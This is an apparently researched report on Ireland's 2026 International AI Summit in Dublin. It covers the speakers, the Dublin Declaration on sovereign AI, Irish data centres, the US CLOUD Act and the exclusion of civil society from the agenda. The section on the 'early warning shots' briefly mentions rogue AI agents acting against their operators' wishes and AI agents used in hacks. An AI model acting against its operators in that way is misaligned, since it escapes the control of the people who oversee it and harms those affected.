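Skills, collaboration and "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" were to come up under all three.

By September the organisers had announced 24 speakers, two of them European commissioners and the rest company executives. Many of the executives came from businesses that use AI rather than develop it, such as the airline Ryanair, the food company Kerry Group and the drugmaker Novartis. The chipmakers Intel, Qualcomm and Analog Devices suited the infrastructure theme. OpenAI was to send its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Neither Hassabis nor anyone from Siemens was on the list yet.

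The morning began with a Riverdance-style routine with live drumming and flashing lights, which Carolan thought failed to move the audience. The speakers' stage had seats on every side. Taoiseach Micheál Martin opened the event and left as soon as Henna Virkkunen had spoken for the Commission. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Mairead McGuinness, an Irish former EU commissioner, chaired a panel of executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson. Hassabis must have spoken by early afternoon, because the news agency AFP had published its report of his warning by 13:21 Irish time.

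### The exhibition and the audience

Delegates mingled over coffee among the exhibits. The government hoped that small Irish companies would benefit most from this part of the day. According to Anglo Celt's *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), they would be able to meet some of the largest AI developers and hear about AI funding from Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies. Smyth hoped they would leave understanding how they could use AI. It is unknown how many small companies came, or whether any found a supplier or a grant there.

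Total attendance is also unclear. In March the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised "over a thousand" participants, but no count from the day appears to be public. Carolan described an audience of mostly middle-aged policy professionals, with officials, technology executives and a few journalists. Several unnamed delegates told her they saw the summit mainly as an exercise in national branding. This is a small sample, but their impression fits the government's stated aim of showing Irish leadership in AI.

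### Which incidents were the "early warning shots"?

Hassabis used the phrase "early warning shots" to describe this year's hacks involving AI agents as a group. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) does not link the phrase to any single case.

Hassabis argued that today's systems are too weak to cause major damage, but that the same security weaknesses will have bigger consequences as the systems improve. He expected serious incidents within one or two years unless companies and governments strengthened security, according to AFP's report in ABC Color, *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026). He gave no probability for this forecast. Hassabis is well placed to judge how fast AI systems are improving because his company builds some of the most advanced ones, but this also gives him a commercial interest in how governments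 respond.

Virkkunen said hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Smith said rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year".

These descriptions cover two different problems. In one, a person uses an AI agent to break into someone else's computers. In the other, an agent does something its own operator did not want. Better network security helps against the first, whoever or whatever is attacking. Preventing the second also requires developers to make their systems more reliable and operators to supervise them.

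On the day of the summit, Zeballos Báez (2026) reported in *Señales de alerta* that the Commission had already requested safety reports from the largest AI developers. Developers have more reason to answer such requests than they had a year earlier, because since August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### How worried were the speakers?

The politicians were generally more reassuring than the two technology executives. Martin urged critics of AI to focus on its positive side and said it would not lead to "displacement" in the public service, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He wanted Ireland to embrace AI's possibilities without "compromising on our core values".

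Martin's assurance about jobs covered only the public service, where the government is the employer and can decide whether to cut posts. It has much less control over private companies. He gave the assurance on a day when thousands of public-sector workers were striking over pay. The day before, Smyth had acknowledged that some people were cautious about AI because they feared losing their jobs, and said she hoped the technology would create new ones.

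Three weeks earlier, at the United Nations in New York, Martin had endorsed a joint declaration calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). When the first speakers were announced in June, he had also said that Europe should combine innovation with public trust and democratic values.

In her speech, Smyth said that Ireland needed to invest in skills, infrastructure and adoption, and that governments had to make sure those foundations were in place. She argued that with "responsible and human-centric AI", people could enjoy the benefits without "needing to worry" about safety, according to Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026). That is a reasonable goal, but Hassabis's timetable suggests it is some way off. If serious incidents could come within two years, companies adopting AI now need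 to worry about security.

Virkkunen expressed concern about trust in her speech, but also considerable optimism. She set out her vision of Europe as the "AI continent" and pointed to EU investments such as the AI factories. She ended with Seamus Heaney's poem "Digging", in which he compares his pen to the spade his father and grandfather used. She said that every generation needs its tools and that AI will be this generation's.

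The Irish Times (2026), in an editorial on the summit, called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential". In debates about AI, "existential" usually refers to threats to humanity's survival, which go well beyond the serious incidents that Hassabis predicted. The question in the editorial's headline, "who controls the machines?", could mean whether people can keep control of AI systems at all, or which people, companies or countries have that control. The summit's speakers dealt with the first question mainly as a matter of security and regulation.

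### What did they want from regulation?

Smith made the clearest case for new laws. He said that legislation had to catch up with innovation, that no company or technology should be above the law, and that some companies needed to get over their "allergy" to regulation. He told journalists beforehand that he wanted "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries, and added that regulation should be sensible and balanced and take account of innovation.

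Hassabis put more weight on balance, saying that governments had to regulate AI while still seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). The headline's comparison suits his warning, because nuclear operators are expected to report and study near misses as well as accidents.

The two men did not clearly disagree. Almost anyone can support "balanced" regulation, whether they want to weaken the AI Act or strengthen it, so differences appear only when a speaker says what a law should require.

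Microsoft's first recommendation was that AI systems have built-in "safety brakes" so that users could shut them off or at least slow them down. Smith considered this especially important where AI controls critical infrastructure or another automated process.

The EU has already legislated for something similar. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or an equivalent. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. But the Omnibus postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act lets companies decide whether to add such stop controls to these systems.

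A brake would also solve only part of the problem Hassabis described. It would help an operator whose own system is misbehaving, but a hospital under attack could not use it to stop an agent that somebody else controls.

The panel of European companies represented businesses outside the AI industry's largest developers. Siemens makes industrial technology, Zalando sells clothes online and Ericsson supplies telecoms networks. McGuinness asked their executives what kind of regulation Europe should pursue, but Carolan's account does not include their answers. It is unclear whether they shared Smith's wish for new laws or wanted fewer rules.

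### American suppliers at a summit about European capacity

The speakers' positions on American technology are harder to compare because Carolan's account includes no direct exchange on the subject. The day's arrangements show that the Irish government and the Commission had somewhat different priorities.

Virkkunen, whose job includes technological sovereignty, promoted Europe's own AI factories. The president of Microsoft, one of Europe's main American suppliers, gave the next big speech of the morning. Ten of the 22 executives announced by September worked for American companies, counting Stripe, which has headquarters in both San Francisco and Dublin. Meta's smart glasses were among the exhibits.

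The presence of these companies was one of the summit's attractions for Irish ministers, who wanted investment and contacts for local businesses. Smith called Ireland "well-positioned" for the future of AI in an Irish Times podcast interview, *Microsoft president Brad Smith*. Such investment can bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue without making Europe less dependent on American technology.

The government launched the Dublin Declaration, with its call for "sovereign" AI, at the same event. A country can buy foreign technology and still insist on rules, alternatives and some control over how it works. Smith's safety brakes are an example of such control. Smith said that users should be able to stop an AI system themselves, so a European electricity company using an American system would not need the supplier's help to stop it.

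### What did the Irish government launch?

Apart from the declaration, the government launched Startup Ireland and a cabinet committee, and Martin announced a forum on AI at work.

| Initiative | Remit | Known money | Known timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Ireland | Connecting founders with funding, mentors, expertise and foreign markets | €21 million for its accelerator programme | Three years for the accelerator |
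| Cabinet committee on AI | Regulation and the impact of AI | None | Plans went to the Cabinet on 13 October |
| Forum on AI at work | Effects on workplaces | None | None |

#### Startup Ireland

Enterprise Ireland's *Startup Directory 2026* (2026) defines Startup Ireland as a national initiative across government, led by Enterprise Ireland. This is broader than Carolan's description of it as an incubator, an organisation that helps very young companies develop. The agency had planned the official launch for 2026 well before the summit, and the summit gave the launch a stage and an international audience.

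The most concrete part is the National Accelerator Programme. An accelerator gives start-ups a period of intensive training and advice, often with some investment. Enterprise Ireland had already announced the programme on 6 May, with a budget of €21 million over three years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Enterprise Ireland announces national accelerator programme at Startup Day* (2026), so the money was not new in October.

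Some of it also replaces existing support, as the programme succeeds the National Digital Research Centre, which ran accelerators for the state. Enterprise Ireland planned to choose the new operators by competitive tender, according to ThinkBusiness' *Enterprise Ireland backed 198 start-ups with €32.9m investment*. It had redesigned the model after feedback from founders and others to offer more specialist programmes, cover the regions more widely, reduce duplication and improve access to mentors who had built companies themselves.

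An even split would give the accelerator €7 million a year. That is about a fifth of the €32.9 million that the agency invested in start-ups in 2025:

€7 million ÷ €32.9 million = 21%

Startup Ireland is also not specifically about AI. It is part of the government's wider plan for competitiveness and productivity, and any promising start-up could benefit. Many of those that benefit will be AI companies. AI was central to the product or service of 52% of the start-ups that the agency supported in 2025, according to Enterprise Ireland's *Over €32 million invested in Irish Startups in 2025* (2026).

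#### The cabinet committee and the forum

Martin chairs the new committee on the regulation and impact of AI, and having the Taoiseach as chair gives the subject more weight. He brought the plans to the Cabinet the day before the summit, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026). In Ireland, a cabinet committee is a smaller group of ministers who discuss a subject before the full government decides. It cannot make law and normally has no budget. It mainly settles differences between departments, which could matter for AI because the enterprise, justice, education and health ministers all have an interest in it.

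Officials prepared a paper on AI in public services for ministers to discuss at a cabinet committee a month later, on 16 November, the day before the Innovation Month ended. In it, they argued that AI should be a catalyst for rethinking how government operates and should improve services and waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). This may not have been the new committee, since the Irish government has several.

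The paper's subject overlaps with that of Martin's workplace forum, because a government that rethinks its operations around AI will probably change what many public servants do, even if nobody loses a job. Martin announced the forum in general terms, and its members and powers are not known. Smyth also pointed to €150 million in the state budget for training workers in AI and digital skills, but that was a separate budget decision, not funding for the forum.

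## What does the Dublin Declaration commit its signatories to?

In the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, governments promised, among other things, to make Europe less dependent on others for AI. This promise is almost certainly not legally binding, which is consistent with a description Carolan quoted of the declaration as a "shared vision".

The declaration has six points of agreement, according to the podcast introduction *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026). The words "trustworthy" and "safe" in the declaration's title describe aims that the EU already pursues through the AI Act. The title also includes "sovereign", which has no equivalent law behind it and has drawn the sharpest criticism.

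### The pledges on sovereignty

The declaration has a separate section on sovereignty. Signatories pledged to "reduce critical dependencies" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, an opinion piece on TechCentral.ie). They also promised to help organisations in Europe keep "effective control" of the data, knowledge and AI tools they rely on.

Neither phrase includes a date, a sum of money or a responsible body. To check the pledge on dependencies, someone would first have to decide which ones are critical and measure how large they are now. Otherwise a government could move one ministry's email to a European supplier and claim to have kept the pledge, even if the same ministry was using more American AI than before.

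The pledge on control means, for example, that a hospital using AI to read scans should be able to carry on if its supplier raises prices or withdraws the product. It would need a way to export its data in a usable form and another system to move to.

EU law already covers some of this. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles that stop customers from switching to a competitor. The GDPR limits what companies can do with personal data. But no general EU rule requires companies or public bodies to use less foreign AI. The AI Act applies to American and European developers alike, so Europe could comply with it and still buy every model from the United States. The promise to reduce dependencies therefore goes further than existing law, though it is also vaguer.

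### Is the declaration legally binding?

The declaration is not an EU legal act, because ministers cannot make EU law at a conference. It would bind governments as an international treaty only if they had meant it to, and the loose wording of the two pledges suggests they did not.

Even a treaty would have limited effect inside Ireland. Under the Irish constitution, an international agreement becomes part of domestic law only if parliament decides it should, and one that costs public money needs the approval of the Dáil, the lower house. An Irish company could not sue the government for failing to reduce a dependency.

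Declarations like this are common in digital policy. On 10 November, the Dutch government published another on Government.nl, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which it labelled a "diplomatic statement". The value of such declarations is mostly political. Officials can cite them when arguing for a budget or a new law, and critics can quote them when a government acts against them.

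### Who signed?

Niamh Smyth signed for Ireland. Boran reported that Italy and Spain were missing from the signature pages two days after the launch and that the text does not explain why. It is unclear whether either has signed since. Boran did not give a total, but naming only two missing countries suggests that most other EU members had signed.

Opposition to digital sovereignty itself probably doesn't explain why Italy and Spain didn't sign. Less than a year earlier, both had joined every other member state in signing a declaration on the subject in Berlin, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). Both countries also host AI factories, so they have more public computing power for AI within their borders than Ireland does. They may have objected to a particular passage or not finished their internal approvals in time.

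The declaration on AI may be confused with another "Dublin Declaration", which 40 countries backed on 12 November at a summit of the European Political Community, a forum that includes many countries outside the EU. That text is about Ukraine and the right of countries to choose their own alliances (Murdoch, 2026, *40 countries tell Russia*), so backing it is not evidence of support for the declaration on AI.

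### What does "sovereignty" mean here?

Boran objected that the declaration does not define sovereignty or name the country or companies on which Europe depends. In her view, the country is obviously the United States, and leaving it out was convenient for the host.

Diplomatic texts often leave out names so that more governments can sign. The missing definition of digital sovereignty is harder to excuse, because the governments already had one. In the Berlin text, the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they described it as the ability of the EU and its members to "act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", while working with partners elsewhere when possible. They added that it did not mean isolation or protectionism.

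The definition matters because different meanings lead to different policies:

- If sovereignty means **European ownership**, governments should favour European suppliers, even when their products are worse or cost more.
- If it means **freedom to choose**, an American product is acceptable as long as the customer could realistically replace it.
- If it means **legal control**, the main concern is which country's courts can give orders to the supplier.

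The Berlin definition is the closest of the three to freedom of choice. A signatory of the Dublin Declaration could defend any of these definitions, so it could say it was keeping its promise while doing very little.

### Ireland's data centres

Boran's main evidence that Ireland is poorly placed to lead on sovereignty comes from a study of the country's data centres. The consultancy KPMG produced it in March 2026 for the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, the ministry that organised the summit. KPMG counted 72 operational data centre buildings, with 1,543 megawatts (MW) of installed capacity for computing equipment. Some 88% of this was in "hyperscale" facilities, the very large kind that big cloud and internet companies use, on just nine sites:

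1,543 MW × 0.88 = about 1,358 MW

1,358 MW ÷ 9 = about 151 MW per site

KPMG named four American companies as examples of operators: Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to national statistics office figures that Boran cited. Homes used 28%.

The sector is still growing. AWS received permission early in 2026 for three more data centres at Cruiserath, in north Dublin. KPMG counted 300 MW of grid connections contracted up to 2030 and another 1,400 MW in development. It also cited an estimate from EirGrid, the national grid operator, of 5,800 MW of additional demand by 2040. That is nearly four times today's installed computing capacity, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

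These numbers show how much Ireland's data centre industry relies on a few American companies, but they are weaker evidence of how much Irish organisations rely on American AI. Many of the data centres serve customers in other countries, and much of the equipment is not used for AI. If AWS moved all its Irish servers to Germany, the Irish figures would fall sharply, but an Irish bank that runs its software on AWS would be just as dependent. A better measure would be how many essential services would stop if a particular supplier withdrew, and how long it would take to replace them.

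KPMG did not try to answer that question. It excluded "national security and digital sovereignty risks" from its study, including those from foreign ownership or control of data centres. A study of energy and economics can reasonably leave out security. But when Ireland signed the Berlin text in November 2025, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment stressed that Europe should make its own decisions about digital infrastructure on the basis of "evidence and concrete risk assessment". Four months later, the study it had commissioned on the country's most important digital infrastructure left those risks out. The department may have assessed them elsewhere, but Boran's criticism is strong on this point.

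### Can American authorities demand data stored in Dublin?

Boran also argued that a server's location gives little protection, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. This is essentially correct, since section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, which the CLOUD Act added in 2018, requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States.

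The CLOUD Act came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in a Dublin data centre. American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that existing law did not cover data stored abroad. The US government took the case to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it as moot after Congress passed the Act. Brad Smith, the keynote speaker at the Dublin summit, was Microsoft's most senior lawyer during the dispute.

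"Washington's reach", as Boran called it, has limits. Under the Act, officials need a legal order to see data on an American company's servers. For the contents of emails or files, this is normally a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. A provider can also challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law. The Act creates a specific procedure for this, but only if that country has the kind of agreement with the United States that Britain and Australia have. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on more general legal principles.

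Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court order is not normally enough on its own to justify sending personal data out of the EU. The order must be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless another ground for the transfer applies. A cloud company can therefore receive an American order to disclose data that European law forbids it to disclose.

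Buying from a European company reduces this risk but does not always remove it. The CLOUD Act applies to providers under the jurisdiction of American courts, which may include a European company with enough business in the United States. Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files but is harder with AI services, which usually have to process the data in readable form.

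Governments knew about this kind of problem before the Dublin summit. In the 2025 text, also known as the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, they wanted Europe's most sensitive data to have effective protection from "extra European laws". The CLOUD Act is an obvious example.

### Can Ireland host American companies and still reduce dependence?

Boran accepted that Ireland had made a "rational bet" on American technology companies, which employ people and pay a good deal of tax. She also mentioned that waste heat from an AWS data centre warms a university campus in Tallaght. But she argued that it was inconsistent for a country to promise to become less dependent while advertising itself as "the most dependable place in Europe to depend on someone else".

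The best reply is that a country can host foreign companies and still widen its choice of suppliers. Smyth's department made this case in 2025, when it presented the Berlin text as a way to strengthen Europe's own capabilities while keeping markets open and systems interoperable. Interoperable systems can exchange data and work together, which makes it easier to replace one of them. On this view, Ireland has no reason to turn AWS away, but it should make sure that an Irish hospital or ministry using AWS could switch to another supplier.

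This answers the charge of hypocrisy if sovereignty means freedom to choose. It is a weaker answer if the concern is legal control, because an American provider remains subject to American courts even if customers can easily leave.

The reply also depends on Ireland working on alternatives, and so far its effort is lopsided. IDA Ireland, the state agency for foreign investment, works with 1,800 multinationals already in the country and aims to attract "the next generation of AI investment", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland can capture the AI dividend while mitigating the risks* (2026). Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced 200 Irish jobs in March. On the European side, Ireland has an AI factory antenna, which Boran compared to a satellite dish "pointed at someone else's sovereignty". That is a little harsh, because an Irish start-up that gets time on a supercomputer in another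 EU country still gains a European option, but the antenna is small next to nine hyperscale sites.

Ireland has an incentive to keep relying on American data centres. It receives the jobs and tax revenue now, while the disadvantages of depending on them are uncertain and would fall partly on customers in other countries.

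## Who had a voice at the Dublin summit, and who did not?

Executives from companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82%) at the International AI Summit. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted the slots from the official agenda five days before the event. European commissioners and Irish ministers had seven slots, and a trade unionist had the last one. The agenda included no academics or civil society organisations, such as charities or campaign groups.

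### The speakers, counted two ways

A second count comes from the summit's website, where on 10 September the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU listed 24 speakers, plus three Irish politicians as hosts. The table counts each of these 27 people once, by the employer named beside their picture. Carolan counted agenda slots, so anyone who appeared twice would count twice.

| Type of speaker | People on the website, 10 September | Slots on the agenda, 9 October |
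|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 22 (81%) | 37 (82%) |
| European Commission | 2 (7%) | 3 (7%) |
| Irish government | 3 (11%) | 4 (9%) |
| Trade unions | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Universities | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **45** |

The shares barely changed as the programme filled up. Without the three hosts, companies made up 92% of the September list (22 of 24).

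Carolan's count probably leaves out the people who chaired panels. Mairead McGuinness, the former commissioner who questioned the European executives, fits none of its categories. The summit may therefore have seemed slightly more varied to the audience than it does in the table.

Executives also disagree with each other. An airline that buys AI wants low prices and a supplier who accepts liability when something goes wrong, and the supplier wants the opposite. But almost everyone on stage represented an organisation that sells, uses or promotes AI. People on whom AI is used, such as patients, job applicants and employees, were barely represented.

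The health panel is the clearest example. The four speakers on "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care" came from Johnson & Johnson, Novartis, Sanofi and Nuritas, an Irish company that uses AI to discover peptides. These companies know a great deal about discovering drugs, but the panel included no hospital manager or patients' group, who would have known more about care.

The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026* promised "strategic dialogue" among political leaders, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics, but the government left academics off the agenda. Even the trade unionists organising a rival event had expected academic institutions to take part. The government's description did not mention unions or civil society, so their absence looks more like a choice than an oversight.

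In the government's defence, researchers had the AI in Science Summit the next day, but that event had a different subject, so it gave people who study AI's effects on jobs or rights no chance to question the executives. Some speakers on the main stage did give warnings, notably Demis Hassabis and Brad Smith, but both run companies that sell the technology.

The summit could have had a more mixed programme. In September 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Google took part in an Irish forum on AI alongside universities, regulators, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the trade union SIPTU, according to the national broadcaster, RTÉ. A wider range of guests was to be expected there, because a university research centre organised the forum to work out Ireland's role in governing AI. Still, it showed that large technology companies were willing to attend alongside civil liberties groups and unions.

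The complaint is not unique to Ireland. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* includes similar criticism of an earlier international summit, where industry set much of the tone. One worry was that companies could end up defining shared terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". The Dublin Declaration raises the same worry because it does not define "sovereign".

### Who was in the audience?

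The organisers expected about 1,500 people, all invited, and had not published the guest list when Carolan wrote about the agenda. Academics and campaigners may have attended without speaking. Anyone could watch the speeches online, so the public was excluded mainly from the conversations between sessions.

Those conversations may have been important because Ireland was chairing the final stage of negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules, including the GDPR. (This was separate from the AI Omnibus, which had become law in July.) Companies with a stake in the package could spend a day in the same building as the ministers and officials responsible for it. There is no evidence that anyone used the summit to lobby on the package, but without a guest list, outsiders cannot tell who had the opportunity.

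### The human rights commission's two letters

On 17 April, six months before the summit, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to a senior official at the enterprise department. In the *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), IHREC's director, Deirdre Malone, called it "critical" to include human rights and equality experts as speakers, panellists and participants, and offered to suggest names.

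IHREC is a state body and one of the authorities responsible for protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act. Its expertise was relevant to the uses of AI that the summit promoted. If a bank's software wrongly turns down loan applicants from certain ethnic groups, for instance, the bank has a discrimination problem as well as a technical one.

Two months later, the department had not replied. Malone (2026), in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*, welcomed the references to trustworthy AI on the summit's new website but found nothing there about fundamental rights. It is unclear whether the department replied after that. None of the 45 slots in Carolan's count went to IHREC.

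### How a trade unionist got onto the agenda

Trade unions had slightly more success, though it took them most of the summer. On 16 July, the Financial Services Union (2026) called on the government to invite unions to take part. Niamh Smyth, the minister for AI, had said that people from government, industry and research would discuss the future of AI in the workplace. The union's general secretary, John O'Connell, objected that employees were missing from that list. The union had already negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on how to manage AI's effects on staff.

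Seven weeks later, the summit still had no worker representatives, according to *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), a notice the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) sent on 4 September. Irish lawmakers then challenged the minister in charge about this at a committee hearing, and the organisers added a CWU representative to the programme.

Carolan linked the addition to the hearing but did not name the minister or report the reply. The link is plausible, because the unions had complained publicly in July and still had no speaker by September. Sinéad Gibney, who asked the parliamentary question about the summit's cost, was also a member of the committee.

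The CWU shared a ten-minute slot, "The Changing World of Work", with Technology Ireland, an employers' group. An even split would have given the CWU, the day's only worker representative, five minutes. Other trade unionists could listen, and the Financial Services Union confirmed in *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* that it would attend.

#### What would more unions have added?

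More trade unionists would probably not have turned the summit into an argument about whether to use AI at all. Kevin Callinan, the general secretary of the public service union Fórsa, said his union was not "in outright opposition to" the technology but wanted workers to benefit from it, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). Workers' representatives may also have been left out of the Irish health service's AI strategy. Callinan complained that none of the 30 organisations that contributed to it represented workers.

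Five days after the summit, the Irish Congress of Trade Unions was preparing to tell politicians that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine attempts to improve the quality of jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). The congress's general secretary, Owen Reidy, wanted workers to have a central role as workplaces change. This practical demand about how employers introduce AI would have suited a conference on adoption.

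#### The government's response

Ministers responded more to the concerns about jobs than to the complaint about speakers. Shortly before the summit, Smyth said she was "cautiously optimistic" about AI but accepted that some people would lose out because certain kinds of work "won't take as many humans" (The Irish Times, *'AI Minister' Niamh Smyth*, 2026). The unions were making a similar point, which makes the government's slowness to invite them harder to understand.

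Unions could have more influence with seats on the Taoiseach's planned forum on AI at work than with a longer conference slot, because a forum can meet repeatedly and examine particular workplaces. The government does not appear to have explained publicly how it chose the summit's speakers.

### The workers' counter summit

The CWU was involved in both the official summit and its main rival. Its branch for technology workers, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), held a Workers' AI Counter Summit at the union's Dublin headquarters on 10 and 11 October. DATA's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) advertised the event with the question "Who gets to shape the future?" and said that workers should not be left out of decisions about AI.

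The programme featured several kinds of organisation missing from the government's agenda. They included SOMO, which researches multinational companies; ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression; 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group; and Oxfam. The technology critic Paris Marx also took part. According to The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026), participants heard that employers were using AI to monitor staff who did not benefit from it, and that parts of the legal profession wanted to "completely eliminate" many entry-level roles.

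John Bohan, one of the organisers, told Carolan that debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests". The counter summit was openly one-sided in the other direction. This is understandable as a correction to the official agenda, but it meant that neither event offered much exchange between the companies and their critics. The Centre for Digital Ethics planned a third event, which it called a "complementary public-interest conversation", on the values and institutions that technology should serve.

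### The protest and the strike

Delegates arriving at the RDS on 14 October passed both protesters and a picket of striking public-sector workers. The two groups had different grievances. The strike was about pay and would have happened without the summit. It closed schools across the country and brought pickets to many public buildings, some within earshot of the summit. Hosford (2026) had reported in *Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’* that the event was expected to go ahead normally.

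The protesters were there because of the summit. Carolan called them a "cluster", which suggests a fairly small group, but gave no number. Their placards were about AI's environmental, social and military uses and effects, and the protesters were among those who criticised the summit for its lack of independent or critical voices.

The official programme touched on their three subjects very unevenly:

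- **Environment.** The organisers listed sustainable energy under infrastructure, as something Europe needs in order to expand AI. This is different from asking how much expansion the environment can take. O’Dochartaigh (2026), in *Environment a major blind spot in the AI Summit agenda*, criticised the omission on the morning of the summit and linked the EU's push for a massive expansion of AI to its concerns about digital sovereignty. The issue is a pressing one in Ireland because its data centres use so much electricity.
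- **Social effects.** The programme covered skills and changes to work, but mostly through the eyes of employers.
- **Military use.** Defence was not among the sectors that the organisers named, although it is one of the sectors in the Commission's Apply AI Strategy. The protesters were therefore raising a subject that belongs to the EU's own plans for AI.

### Was it mainly national branding?

The delegates who told Carolan that the summit was mostly national branding were guessing at the government's motives, but ministers had been open about wanting publicity for Ireland. In March, Smyth said in a Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announcement that the summit would show "what Irish leadership looks like on the world stage" and cement the country's role as "the premier destination for the next generation of technology". She also wanted to influence European policy on AI.

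The list of speakers suits the aim of attracting investment better than the aim of influencing European policy. A government that wants investment has good reason to fill a stage with executives who might provide it. But to influence policy, it needs to know where a policy might fail, and people outside industry are often the first to notice. The June pitch to exhibitors in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* (2026) also fits the investment aim better, since it offered them an audience of policymakers, business leaders, investors and media.

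Some policy work took place around the event. The Dublin Declaration needed the agreement of other governments, and digital ambassadors from the member states were due to meet informally in the city the next day. Neither required dozens of executives on stage, so the summit may have been largely promotional even if the diplomacy around it was serious.

Carolan (2026) put the criticism more sharply four days later in an opinion piece, *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?*, calling Ireland's strategy of attracting foreign investment "a pair of golden handcuffs" and describing the government's behaviour as deferential to large technology companies. Ireland has a lot to lose, since Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of its corporate tax in 2025. In the week before the summit, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, warned that the new budget deepened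 the state's dependence on this kind of revenue.

However, seven of the 22 executives on the September list came from Irish companies, including the start-ups Jentic, Equal1 and Deciphex, and another five came from elsewhere in Europe, so deference to American companies does not fully explain the choice of speakers. The government was promoting Irish businesses as well as trying to attract foreign ones, which fits the delegates' explanation somewhat better than Carolan's.

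## What did the AI in Science Summit launch?

The main launch at the AI in Science Summit was a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge computing power, AI models, data or money to European researchers. The European Commission also launched three websites and presented new guidelines on generative AI in research, and CERN announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral.

Much of this is connected to RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, but RAISE was almost a year old by then. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) mistakenly used the name for the new pledging scheme.

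| Initiative | Origin | New in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Pilot launch in Copenhagen, November 2025 | Three websites |
| Pledging scheme | Commission plan, October 2025 | Launch with seven organisations |
| Living Guidelines | First edition, 2024 | Fourth version |
| CERN and Mistral's physics model | October 2026 | Statement of intent |

### From Copenhagen to Dublin

The European Commission planned political sessions for the summit, along with workshops on AI's effects on each scientific field. The Commission wanted scientists, business leaders, investors and policymakers to discuss what investment and policies would help.

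One of the speakers was Sascha Caron, a physicist at Radboud University and Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. In a keynote on the second day, he argued that Europe must invest quickly and on a large scale in its own AI infrastructure to remain a scientific leader, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

The previous summit took place in Copenhagen on 3 and 4 November 2025. The University of Copenhagen and the Commission organised it and invited the same four groups, according to the European Commission's *AI in Science Summit 2025* (2025). The summit's main purpose was to launch RAISE. The Dublin summit came less than a year later, which is early to expect scientific results from a new research programme.

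### How does RAISE work?

The European Commission proposed RAISE in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the companion to the Apply AI Strategy. It wanted to address Europe's fragmented research funding and effort, scientists' trouble getting computing power and datasets, and worldwide competition for the best researchers.

RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no campus. Researchers stay at their own universities and use shared computing power, data, expertise and funding. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said it would serve people as different as a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*.

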